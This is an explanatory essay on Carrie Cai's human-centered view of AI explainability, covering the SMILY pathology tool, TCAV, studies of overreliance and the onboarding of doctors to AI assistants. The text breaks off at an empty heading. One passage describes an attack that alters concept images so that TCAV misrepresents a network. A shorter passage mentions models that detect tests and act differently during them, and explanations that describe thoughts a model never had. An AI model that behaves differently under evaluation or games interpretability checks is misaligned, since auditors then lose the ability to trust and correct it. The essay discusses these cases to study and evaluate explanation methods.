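# Carrie J. Cai on human-centered explainability: judging explanations by their use to people

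## What does Carrie Cai think an explanation of an AI system is for?

Carrie J. Cai is a human-computer interaction researcher at Google DeepMind who studies how people work with AI systems. Many of these systems use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than rules written by a programmer. Even the people who build a network often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer, and researchers in explainability (or interpretability) try to find the reasons. In Cai's papers, an explanation is meant to help people predict what a system will do, rely on it only as far as it is reliable, and change its behaviour when it is not doing what they want.

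Cai is not known to have written a manifesto on what explanations are for, so any account of Cai's view must be inferred from co-authored papers, short research statements and a few public remarks.

Cai came to explainability through education. After degrees in human biology and education at Stanford, Cai earned a doctorate in computer science in MIT's User Interface Design group, building "wait-learning" tools that let people practise vocabulary in idle moments, such as while waiting for a reply to a message. According to Cai's home page, Cai moved to Google in October 2017 and is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, leading work on human-AI interaction in the People + AI Research group (PAIR).

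### Three tests of an explanation

Cai and various co-authors repeatedly ask the same questions about the people in their studies. The grouping into three tests is an inference from the papers, not a scheme Cai has proposed.

One question is whether an explanation helps the user form a correct mental model, an idea of how the system behaves that is good enough to predict what it will do. For example, a driver who knows that a navigation app doesn't account for roadworks can guess which of its routes will be blocked.

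An explanation can also be judged by whether the user's trust is calibrated, meaning that the user accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A writer with calibrated trust in a spell-checker accepts its correction of "recieve" and rejects its correction of a colleague's surname. Accepting both corrections would be overreliance.

The last is steerability, or controllability, which is how far a user can change the system's behaviour in the way they intend. For example, a user has some control over a music app if they ask for slower songs and the songs it plays next are slower, not just different.

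All three concerns appear in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019). The team built SMILY, a prototype that lets pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) search past cases for images resembling a new one. They assumed that no algorithm could capture an expert's idea of similarity for every case, because what matters in an image changes with the diagnosis. A doctor who gets irrelevant results may abandon the tool, even where it would have helped. The team therefore added controls for redirecting the search, and found that the pathologists also used them to work out how the algorithm behaved.

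That finding broadens the usual idea of an explanation. The pathologists gained some of their understanding of the network by manipulating it and seeing how its output changed, without being given a text or diagram about it. This is the best reason to count control among the tests, since control might otherwise look like a separate virtue of good software.

Cai and colleagues report that their tools increased users' trust without reducing diagnostic accuracy. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that users' trust matched how reliable the tools were. If a system is often wrong, a good explanation should make people trust it less.

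### What Cai has said directly

Cai's plainest first-person statement is on a Google research page, where Cai writes, "I believe AI systems should be designed to augment human agency". Cai describes starting from the capabilities and limits of human intelligence to make AI usable, so that people's interactions with it are "more productive, enjoyable, and fair". Cai does not mention explanation or faithfulness to the model there. On the home page, Cai lists the focus as "Controllable AI" and people's interaction with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One can reasonably infer that Cai values explanations as a means to agency, though Cai does not say so directly.

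Cai came closer to an argument in a 2022 Google interview about music, *Go with the flow state*. Cai observed that a model may compose music that sounds like Bach without enabling a person to make beautiful music with it. Someone composing a song might want a cheerful opening, then rising tension, then a sombre close, and may have no easy way to tell the model so. Cai said that people can lose their sense of agency and authorship as a result, and that "steering tools" built with colleagues at Google had significantly raised users' sense of creative ownership and their trust. The complaint here is entirely about control, since even a perfect account of the model's inner workings would not have helped the composer unless it also gave them a way to ask for the sombre ending.

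Cai has also given three keynote talks close to the subject, but little survives of them in public beyond names, dates and speaker biographies:

- In March 2020 Cai was the keynote speaker at a workshop on explainable smart systems attached to the conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI), which the organisers moved online. Their page, ExSS-ATEC's *About the Workshop* (2020), has a biography but no title or abstract for the talk.
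- In October 2022 Cai was to speak for fifty minutes on "Human-AI Collaboration in Medicine" at IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation. The programme, IEEE VIS's *Visualization in Biomedical AI* (2022), again has a biography and no abstract.
- In April 2023 Cai spoke at CHI, a leading conference in human-computer interaction. The home page gives only the theme, trust and reliance in human-AI teams.

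The biographies offer a little evidence. Both describe Cai's research as ranging from tools that help doctors steer cancer-diagnostic systems in real time to ways of onboarding people to AI assistants, or preparing them before they start work. The 2020 audience had come to hear about explainability from a speaker whose credentials were in steering and onboarding.

The 2023 talk shares its theme with a workshop at the previous year's CHI. In *Workshop on Trust and Reliance in AI-Human Teams (TRAIT)*, Bansal, Smith-Renner and colleagues described the goal as knowing when to rely on an algorithm's output and when to override it, which amounts to calibrated trust. They also warned that the field had no agreed definition of trust. Some researchers study what people do with a system's output, while others study the beliefs behind those actions. Displaying a system's confidence had helped calibration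 in one earlier study and hindered it in another. Cai did not co-write the proposal, so it indicates what the talk was probably about but not what Cai argued.

The other sources are Cai's papers, nearly all of which have several authors. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the writing, and the last is often the senior person who guided it. Authors in the middle may have contributed anything from a central experiment to some advice. By this convention, the medical papers are the best evidence of Cai's own views. Cai's publication list shows Cai as first author of the SMILY paper above, of *Hello AI* (2019), on what doctors need when they are introduced to an AI assistant, and of a 2021 case study on onboarding. Cai is also first author of a 2019 paper on explanations that use examples.

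Cai is the last author on several later papers about steering, including *AI Chains* (2022), which concerns splitting a task among several calls to a language model, and a 2020 study of tools for composing music with AI. On some of the best-known work, Cai is a middle author, third of six on *Generative Agents* (2023) and fourth of seven on the paper that introduced concept activation vectors. So the concept activation vectors paper is weak evidence of Cai's own opinions, even if people often cite it as such.

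A view that recurs across papers with different co-authors is more likely to be Cai's than one that appears once. But Michael Terry, a colleague at Google, co-wrote the SMILY paper, both onboarding papers and most of the language-model work, and nothing in the record separates Terry's views from Cai's.

### How this differs from asking whether an explanation is true

Many researchers ask first whether an explanation is an accurate account of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. If engineers train a second program on human-written explanations and use it to write a paragraph about each of the model's decisions, the paragraphs may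 read well but won't necessarily describe what the model did.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of a model's answers. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance cannot serve as evidence of faithfulness, though they accept that it matters for judging whether an explanation is useful.

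The imaginary system easily passes the test of calibrated trust. It would probably fail the test of control, because a user who wanted to change the answer could not rely on the highlighting to show which words to edit. So a false explanation can satisfy some of Cai's three concerns more easily than others, and this objection applies most strongly to studies that measure only trust.

What to measure depends on why people need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that many systems don't need one. Software that sorts mail by postal code can go unexplained because the task is well understood and long tested. People need explanations when the designers could not state the problem completely. Their example is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.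 SMILY also fits this description, because nobody could have specified in advance which kind of similarity a pathologist would care about in the next case.

Doshi-Velez and Kim then distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation:

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on a real task, or on part of one | Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help |
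| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, on a simplified task | Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody; a formal measure stands in for people | Researchers compare how few features each model uses |

Methods lower in the table cost less but give weaker evidence about an explanation's use to people. The value of a formal measure depends on the earlier human studies that justify it.

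Most of Cai's studies are application-grounded. Pathologists evaluated SMILY, though as a prototype outside their daily practice, and 14 professional designers tried PromptInfuser, a later tool for building mock-ups with a language model. The studies don't fit the category perfectly, because Doshi-Velez and Kim want to know whether people do the task better, for example by catching more errors. The summaries of Cai's language-model studies mostly report that participants felt they had more control, understood better and used less mental effort. These are results about people, but people can feel more in control than they are.

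### Concept activation vectors

The same technique can serve as both an explanation and a control, and Cai co-wrote a paper on each use. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Each list can be treated as a point in space. SMILY's network turns each image into 128 numbers, and images that look alike end up close together. Directions in such a space can also carry meaning. In some word embeddings, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", so that direction corresponds to gender, although nobody trained the network on the concept.

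A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction of this sort that people define with examples. To make one, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures for contrast. They run both sets through the network and record its internal values at one layer. Then they train a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to tell the striped pictures from the random ones. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

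If $f(x)$ is the list of internal values for picture $x$, the classifier finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot f(x) + b$ positive for striped pictures and negative for the rest. The CAV is $w$ scaled to length one. For example, if a network has only two internal values, and striped pictures cluster around the point (3, 1) and the others around (1, 1), the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the clusters. The CAV is the arrow (1, 0), perpendicular to that line.

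The network needs no retraining, and the concept can be one its designers didn't have in mind. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine as examples. But the direction depends on what the examples have in common, regardless of what the user calls it. When the team made a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest.

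To turn the direction into an explanation, Kim and colleagues test whether the network's score for "zebra" rises when the internal values move a tiny step along the stripes CAV. They repeat this for every zebra picture in a set and report the share for which the score rises. This is a global explanation because it describes how the model treats a whole class, whereas a saliency map is local because it shows how much each pixel affected the output for a single picture. Even a random set of pictures will yield a CAV, so the team recomputes each concept's CAV, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random pictures, and discards the concept unless its score differs consistently from one half.

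SMILY lets users control a search with the same kind of direction. Pathologists mark some images that show a feature, such as fused glands, and the system learns a CAV for it. When a doctor moves the slider for that feature, the software shifts the query's position along the CAV, without changing the network, and fetches the images nearest to the new position. In the two-number example, a query at (1, 2) might move to (2.5, 2), where the nearest images include striped ones.

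A slider like this is useful only if the direction behind it tracks fused glands in the network's space. If it tracks something else, such as a stain that also appeared in the marked images, the doctor will get more images with that stain.

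## Why is faithfulness to the model not enough, and why is it still needed?

In the paper that introduced concept activation vectors, Kim and colleagues describe two related experiments. In one, they check whether their explanations agree with what a network relies on. In the other, people read saliency maps of the same kind of network and do hardly better than guessing.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues call their method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Let $f(x)$ again be the list of internal values for picture $x$, let $h$ be the part of the network that turns those values into a score for "zebra", and let $v$ be the CAV for stripes. The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the zebra score rises with each internal value. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is then

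$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

In the earlier example with two internal values, the CAV for stripes was (1, 0). If the gradient for a picture is (0.5, −2), then $S = 0.5 \times 1 + (-2) \times 0 = 0.5$. $S$ is positive, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score.

If $S$ is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of $S$, so stripes may push the network only weakly towards "zebra" in those 80 pictures, and 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

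Over many runs, a meaningless direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, so its average TCAV score should be near 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore run a two-sided t-test on the scores from repeated runs and keep a concept only if its average differs significantly from 0.5. In one widely used image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer but failed this test, so they discarded it.

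### What the networks used and what people saw

To check whether the scores were faithful, the team needed networks whose behavior they could determine in another way. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object. In the others, random words replaced some of the captions, so a picture of a cab might have "rabbit" written at the bottom. The team trained four networks, each on captions with a different level of reliability.

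A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. To estimate which, the team tested each network on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had been relying on the object. This gave an approximate ground truth, which the TCAV scores closely matched. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the object concept scored high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the object's TCAV score rose.

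The team then showed saliency maps to 50 online workers, using the networks with the most and the least reliable captions. Each worker looked at four pictures at a time with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption had been to the network and how confident they were. They identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

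The fault could lie in the maps or in how people read them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with random weights produced saliency maps similar to those of trained networks, which suggests that some maps are not very faithful. But even with an accurate map, a worker has to judge whether the bright patches on the cab outweigh those on the word, and generalise from four pictures to the whole class. TCAV spares the user both steps by giving one number per concept.

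But the paper doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores. The team compared the scores with the ground truth by calculation and never showed them to the 50 workers. Someone who saw a score of 0.8 for stripes might well take it for the share of the decision that stripes explain. TCAV passed a test of faithfulness, but the team tested only saliency maps with people, and those failed. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how the two would compare with the same readers.

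The closest thing to a user test of TCAV involved one doctor. The team applied the method to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to aneurysms that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight. The explanation was useful because it was faithful; if it had identified the wrong feature, her correction would have been wrong too.

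### True explanations that people cannot use

An explanation can be true of a model without helping anyone. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. If a network classifies a handwritten 5 as a 3, the explanation might be a slightly altered picture that it classifies as a 5. Anyone can confirm this by feeding the altered picture to the network. But the alteration can be too small for a person to see, as Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*.

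Delaney and colleagues asked 42 people to edit digits that a neural network had misread so that it would get them right, and compared their edits with those of four standard algorithms. Many such algorithms look for the smallest change that works, but people made larger changes that brought the digit closer to a typical example of the right number. The researchers also cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual methods included any user evaluation. Most of the field had assumed that people would find these explanations helpful.

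### Examples that make people feel they understand

Cai led a much larger test of example-based explanations, *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019), with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network guesses what it is. If the network fails to recognise someone's drawing of an avocado, a "normative" explanation shows other people's drawings of avocados from the training data. A "comparative" explanation shows similar drawings of other things, such as pears or potatoes.

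After a failure, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's views of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. Another possible reason, according to Delaney and colleagues, is that users could see drawings from several wrong classes at once.

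Users can feel that they understand a system without having a correct mental model of it. The researchers could have tested users' mental models by asking them to predict which of their next drawings the network would fail to recognise. The ratings of capability are even harder to interpret than the ratings of understanding, because they went up just after the network had made a mistake. A comparative example that reveals how easily the network confuses avocados with pears might lower the network's capability rating but help the user predict its mistakes. Cai and her co-authors conclude that each kind of example has advantages depending on the goal, which is compatible with this reading.

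### When an explanation persuades

The main objection to judging explanations by their use is that doing so can reward persuasion. People may like an explanation, feel better informed and accept more of the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, found a mild form of this in two experiments in which 349 people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. Some saw each reading next to three labelled training pictures, chosen as the closest matches using information from the network itself. The others saw three unrelated digits. In one case, the network had read a 6 as a 0, and the examples were 0s that looked like 6s.

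People then rated their agreement that the answer was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). With examples, the average rating of wrong answers rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Ratings of right answers did not reliably change. The effect is small, and people still mostly saw that the answers were wrong. Some may have given a higher rating to mean only that the mistake was understandable. The examples didn't raise trust in the system as a whole, which depended on how many errors people saw.

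These examples had some claim to be faithful, since the researchers used the network's own features to find them. They still moved people's judgement in the wrong direction, so faithfulness doesn't stop an explanation from misleading people.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. They noticed that earlier studies reporting better decisions with explanations had used AI systems far more accurate than the people. Anything that makes people agree with such a system will improve their results, even if they understand nothing about it. So the team chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The study had 1,626 participants.

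On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%. When people also saw highlights on the words behind the AI's answer, their accuracy was 88%, not significantly different. Across the tasks, explanations often helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the net change was minimal.

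On the law school questions, 63% of participants who saw one type of expert-written explanation said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the participants who saw the explanations were no more accurate, so ratings alone would have made these explanations look successful.

The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's preferred answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers suggest that participants saw it make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

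Later studies have examined when explanations reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, and that many won't read an explanation if it takes as much work as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, and they worked better when they were easier to follow. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

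These explanations helped even though the AI in the mazes was simulated, so they couldn't describe a real model's reasoning. They helped when they made the answer easier to check. That works for a maze, where a person can confirm the route, but answers about many medical images can't be checked so quickly.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that scored the importance of each feature increased overreliance, while explanations that gave examples reduced it. People who saw examples outperformed both the AI and people working alone. The sample was small, and most participants had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts.

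A difference in the examples may explain why this study and Ford's got opposite results. Chen and colleagues showed participants the AI's predictions for two similar cases along with the true answers, so participants could see when it had got a similar case wrong. Ford and colleagues showed labelled training pictures, which made a mistake look reasonable without revealing how often the network made similar ones. If so, examples are most useful when they show a model's failures, even though people may then like the model less.

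The persuasion objection is strongest against studies that ask people how much they understand or how helpful they found an explanation. It is weaker against studies of calibrated trust if researchers include cases where the model is wrong and count how often people accept its answer, which the QuickDraw study did not do.

### Manipulating a concept explanation

TCAV's agreement with the ground truth in the caption experiment also depends on concept pictures that nobody has tampered with. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone who can alter these pictures can change the result without touching the model. They found the average internal values that the network produces for pictures of honeycombed textures. Then they took pictures of corgis and adjusted the pixels of each, by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, to move the network's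 internal values for that picture towards the average.

A person still sees a corgi in each altered picture, but the network now represents the set as having something in common with honeycombs, so the resulting CAV points towards honeycombs. TCAV then rates the corgi concept as important to how the network recognises a honeycomb. Brown and Kvinge used a similar method to make stripes seem unimportant for recognising zebras. Pictures altered using one network also misled TCAV on networks of other designs, so an attacker doesn't need a copy of the model being inspected.

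A user study would be unlikely to reveal this, because the concept has a familiar name, the examples look right and the score is easy to read. Someone would have to compare the explanation with the network's behaviour, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed the captions.

### The case for starting with the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's computation by working out what its internal values represent and how each layer produces the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out an agenda for the field. Its co-authors include Martin Wattenberg, the second author of the TCAV paper, so the two approaches share people as well as techniques.

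The best argument for putting faithfulness first concerns models that may mislead their users. A system that assesses loan applications might give low income as the reason for its refusals when it is relying on the applicant's postcode. Because low income and certain postcodes usually go together, users who believe the explanation will predict the system's decisions fairly well, and may even learn when to overrule it. The explanation is useful by those measures, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about the postcode.

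The auditor could change the postcode alone, but only after suspecting that it matters. Behavioural tests are also less informative if a model can detect a test and act differently during it. In these situations, an accurate account of the internal computation would be worth having even if only a few specialists could read it.

It is unclear whether anyone can produce an account that is faithful to the model. Neel Nanda, an early figure in mechanistic interpretability, leads Google DeepMind's work in the field. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead", because Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

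Much of the field's recent work has used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept a person can recognise. With a CAV, the user chooses the concept and supplies examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without either, and people then have to work out what each feature means.

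*SAEBench* (2025) provides a common set of tests for these tools. One measures how well a few features can detect a property of a text. Others measure whether researchers can use the features to remove knowledge from a model or to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation. Even the test of whether features are interpretable is automatic, with a language model in place of the human reader. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is functionally-grounded evaluation. Researchers have since questioned the tests too, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

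Nanda's team has gone further in judging interpretability by practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on "proxy tasks", smaller tasks that stand in for the real problem, and tries simple methods before inventing complicated ones. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on a model's awareness that it was being tested. In that work, a simple form of steering, which directly adjusts the model's internal values, was more effective than complex methods. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, among the people associated with this pragmatic approach.

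Cai and Nanda's team both reject the idea that an explanation is good simply because it describes the model, but they mean different things by "useful". For Nanda's team, a detector that reliably picks out deceptive answers is useful even if nobody understands how it works. In Cai's studies, the person using the system has to be better off, so the detector would count only if it helped someone decide what to trust or change.

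The pragmatic approach also faces a version of the persuasion objection. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores will end up pursuing the scores. One example is a technique that turns a model's internal values into written explanations. Researchers can't trace which part of those values produced a given sentence, and the text can describe thoughts the model never had. A clear, convincing explanation of this kind could leave an auditor more confident but less well informed.

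## What do doctors need to know and control when they work with an imperfect model?

SMILY shows a pathologist past tissue images with their diagnoses and leaves the diagnosis of the new case to the pathologist. In early sessions with three pathologists, Cai and colleagues learned that the pathologists wanted to specify which similarities counted in the search. One explained that inflammation might matter at one point in a case and be a distraction at another.

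### Three ways to redirect a search

The first of SMILY's tools, refine-by-region, lets a doctor crop the part of the image that matters, such as a single gland, and search for similar crops. The network accepts only certain shapes, so if the doctor draws a long thin box, SMILY outlines in red the area the network will actually receive.

Some features run through the whole image and have no edges to crop. Pathologists described them with words like "silky" and "sheets". For these, refine-by-example lets the doctor mark search results that look right. The software averages the embeddings of the marked images and searches for images close to that average, ignoring the original image.

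Refine-by-concept is the slider that uses a CAV. Two pathologists labelled 100 images for features that matter in prostate cancer, and the team trained a direction $V$ for each feature. Moving a slider to +0.5 changes the query from $q$ to

$$q' = q + 0.5V$$

Suppose that each embedding has two numbers instead of 128, that the query is (2, 1), and that the direction for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the slider adds half of that direction, (0.3, 0.4), to the query, so the new query is (2.3, 1.4). The database holds image A, with separate glands, at (1.8, 0.8), and image B, with fused glands, at (2.5, 1.7). At first, A is 0.28 away from the query and B is 0.86 away, so A ranks first. After the slider moves, A is 0.78 away and B is 0.36 away, so B ranks first.

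When people moved a slider to reduce "fused glands", they expected to see separate glands, but the search sometimes returned tissue with no glands at all. The team fixed this by training the slider's direction against images of the opposite feature instead of random images.

To test the tools, the team asked pathologists to rate how strongly a requested feature appeared in the search results, without telling them which results had been refined. On a 7-point scale, the sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4, and refine-by-example raised it from 2.8 to 4.6. Another pathologist, who wasn't told which features the sliders controlled, identified most of them from the results. For fused glands, this pathologist also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. At its highest setting, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots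 that looked like heavily fused glands.

### Twelve pathologists and six contested images

In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three images and a conventional interface for the other three. The conventional interface showed the most similar images in ranked order, with no refinement tools.

| Average rating out of 7 | SMILY | Conventional interface |
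|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Benevolence of the system | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Willingness to keep using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. They mostly stayed on the first page of SMILY's results and changed the search, whereas with the conventional interface they paged through results looking for something relevant.

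The choice of interface had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55). If the two interfaces were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. But the study covered only 72 diagnoses, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss. Cai and colleagues say detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial.

The team measured trust through ratings of capability and benevolence, and benevolence rose far more. Doctors may well see a tool as benevolent because it responds to their requests, but that doesn't show that its results are right. The team could have measured calibration by including some searches that returned misleading images and counting how often the pathologists followed them.

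### Testing the algorithm without an explanation

The pathologists also used the tools to investigate how the search worked. When SMILY returned surprising images, they theorized about what the network was responding to. One suspected that a second gland in the picture was affecting the results and wanted to crop it out to check.

Another pathologist kept getting images of PIN, a precancerous change in the prostate, and began to wonder whether it was also in the patient's tissue. The images might be a search error that the doctor should ignore, or they might show something the doctor had overlooked and prevent a wrong diagnosis. To find out which, pathologists removed whatever they thought was skewing the results and ran the search again.

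Cropping lets the doctor run a small experiment on the network. If the PIN images disappear when the doctor crops out one gland, that gland caused them to appear. The doctor then knows which gland to examine, but still has to decide whether it shows PIN.

An advantage of this kind of test is that the pathologists saw the search respond to a change they had made, whereas an explanation can misrepresent the model's reasoning, as the highlighting did in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. The pathologists could still misinterpret the response. One suspected that the system was trying to mimic the human brain. Cai and colleagues recorded such mental models but did not test whether they were correct or helped anyone predict the next set of results.

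Cai and colleagues argue that research on transparency has focused on generating explanations, and that users could take an active part in interpreting a model by testing their own hunches. Their examples of research that generates explanations include TCAV and Cai's own QuickDraw study. They want to combine the two approaches, since a doctor could read an explanation and then test it. The argument is shared by 11 co-authors, four of whom, including Cai, also worked on TCAV. But Cai is the first author, and of Cai's papers this one comes closest to a general statement of the position.

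Refinement also carries a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Some pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, but the refinement itself may have caused this. The extent of gland fusion helps to separate grade 3 prostate cancer from the more severe grade 4. A doctor who suspects grade 4 and turns up the fused-glands slider will tend to see more grade 4 images, whatever the patient's tissue looks like. One participant worried about this and asked how much of the response just reflected their own interpretation.

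Cai and colleagues found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, though a study of this size could easily have missed such an effect. They suggest the software could show doctors refinements they haven't tried, or alert them when a refinement has added evidence for a diagnosis they aren't considering.

### What pathologists ask about a new assistant

Pathologists can't learn some facts about a model, such as who labelled its training data, by experimenting with sliders. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer, to learn what they would want to know about such an assistant.

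The pathologists wanted far more than the reasons for a single prediction. In a later paper, Cai and several of the same co-authors sorted their questions into four groups:

- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the assistant performs overall, and on the cases that doctors themselves find difficult.
- **Functionality:** what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history.
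- **Medical point of view:** whose diagnoses it learned from, and whether it tends to grade cancers severely or leniently.
- **Design objective:** what its developers optimised it for, such as missing as few tumours as possible or raising few false alarms.

The pathologists compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion. They know the colleague's standards and how well those match their own. For example, a doctor who knows that a colleague grades severely will give less weight to a high grade from that colleague than to the same grade from a lenient one. A saliency map can't supply that background, because it explains only the model's output for one patient's tissue.

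In the interviews, pathologists said what they wanted to know, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. For example, hearing that eminent specialists labelled the data could make a doctor trust the assistant more, even when it is wrong.

### From accuracy figures to a strategy

When the team tried to write an introduction to a real assistant, which marks and grades areas of cancer on images of prostate biopsies, they found that they couldn't answer many of these questions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the onboarding materials then became a "boundary object", something that lets people from different fields work together despite their different methods. In this case, those people were engineers, designers and doctors.

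The team first tried standard performance measures, such as precision and recall. Recall for grade group 2 is the share of true group 2 biopsies that the model labels as group 2. But when a doctor thinks a biopsy is group 2 and the model labels it group 1, the doctor wants to know how often the model is right in such disagreements. The doctor can't work this out from the model's recall, because the answer also depends on how often the doctor grades too high. The pathologists didn't know how their own strengths and weaknesses compared with the model's.

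Meanwhile, the engineers had begun comparing the model with general pathologists working without it. They found that one of the model's main advantages was in telling group 1 from group 2, where it could stop doctors from grading a group 1 cancer too high. The onboarding materials therefore advised doctors who were unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was group 1.

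After a trial of the assistant, pathologists said this advice was the most useful part of the materials. It doesn't explain why the model is better at the distinction, and nobody could judge whether it is faithful to the model, because it doesn't describe what the model computes. Its value depends on the comparison behind it. If the engineers had measured the doctors' errors badly, the advice would have led them to consult the assistant at the wrong times.

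Other questions exposed gaps in the data. Pathologists asked how the model handled particular difficulties, such as crushed tissue, but the people labelling the training images had recorded only the cancer grade. New expert labels are expensive, and the team labelled the difficult subtypes only after the model stopped improving, mainly to find out where it was going wrong. The same labels then let the team tell doctors about the model's weak points.

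The doctors' reactions also changed how the team trained the model. The doctors were much more worried about missed tumours than about false alarms, because a doctor can review a false alarm but may never look again at an area the assistant did not flag. So the team tuned the model to miss fewer patches of tumour. They also gathered more training examples of patterns that the pathologists themselves found hard to classify.

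Some of the model's mistakes would have bewildered doctors who hadn't been warned about them. For example, it might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. Different engineers knew about different quirks, so the team had to collect this knowledge before telling users that the model had learned visual patterns and not biology.

The wording of a question could affect how useful the answer was. When the team asked an engineer from another group what that group's model took as input, the engineer said "images and metadata". The team then asked what the model did not take in that a doctor would normally consider, and the engineer mentioned that it had not been trained on how a disease progresses over time. That answer is far more useful to a doctor deciding whether to overrule the model.

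### Did the assistant and the advice help?

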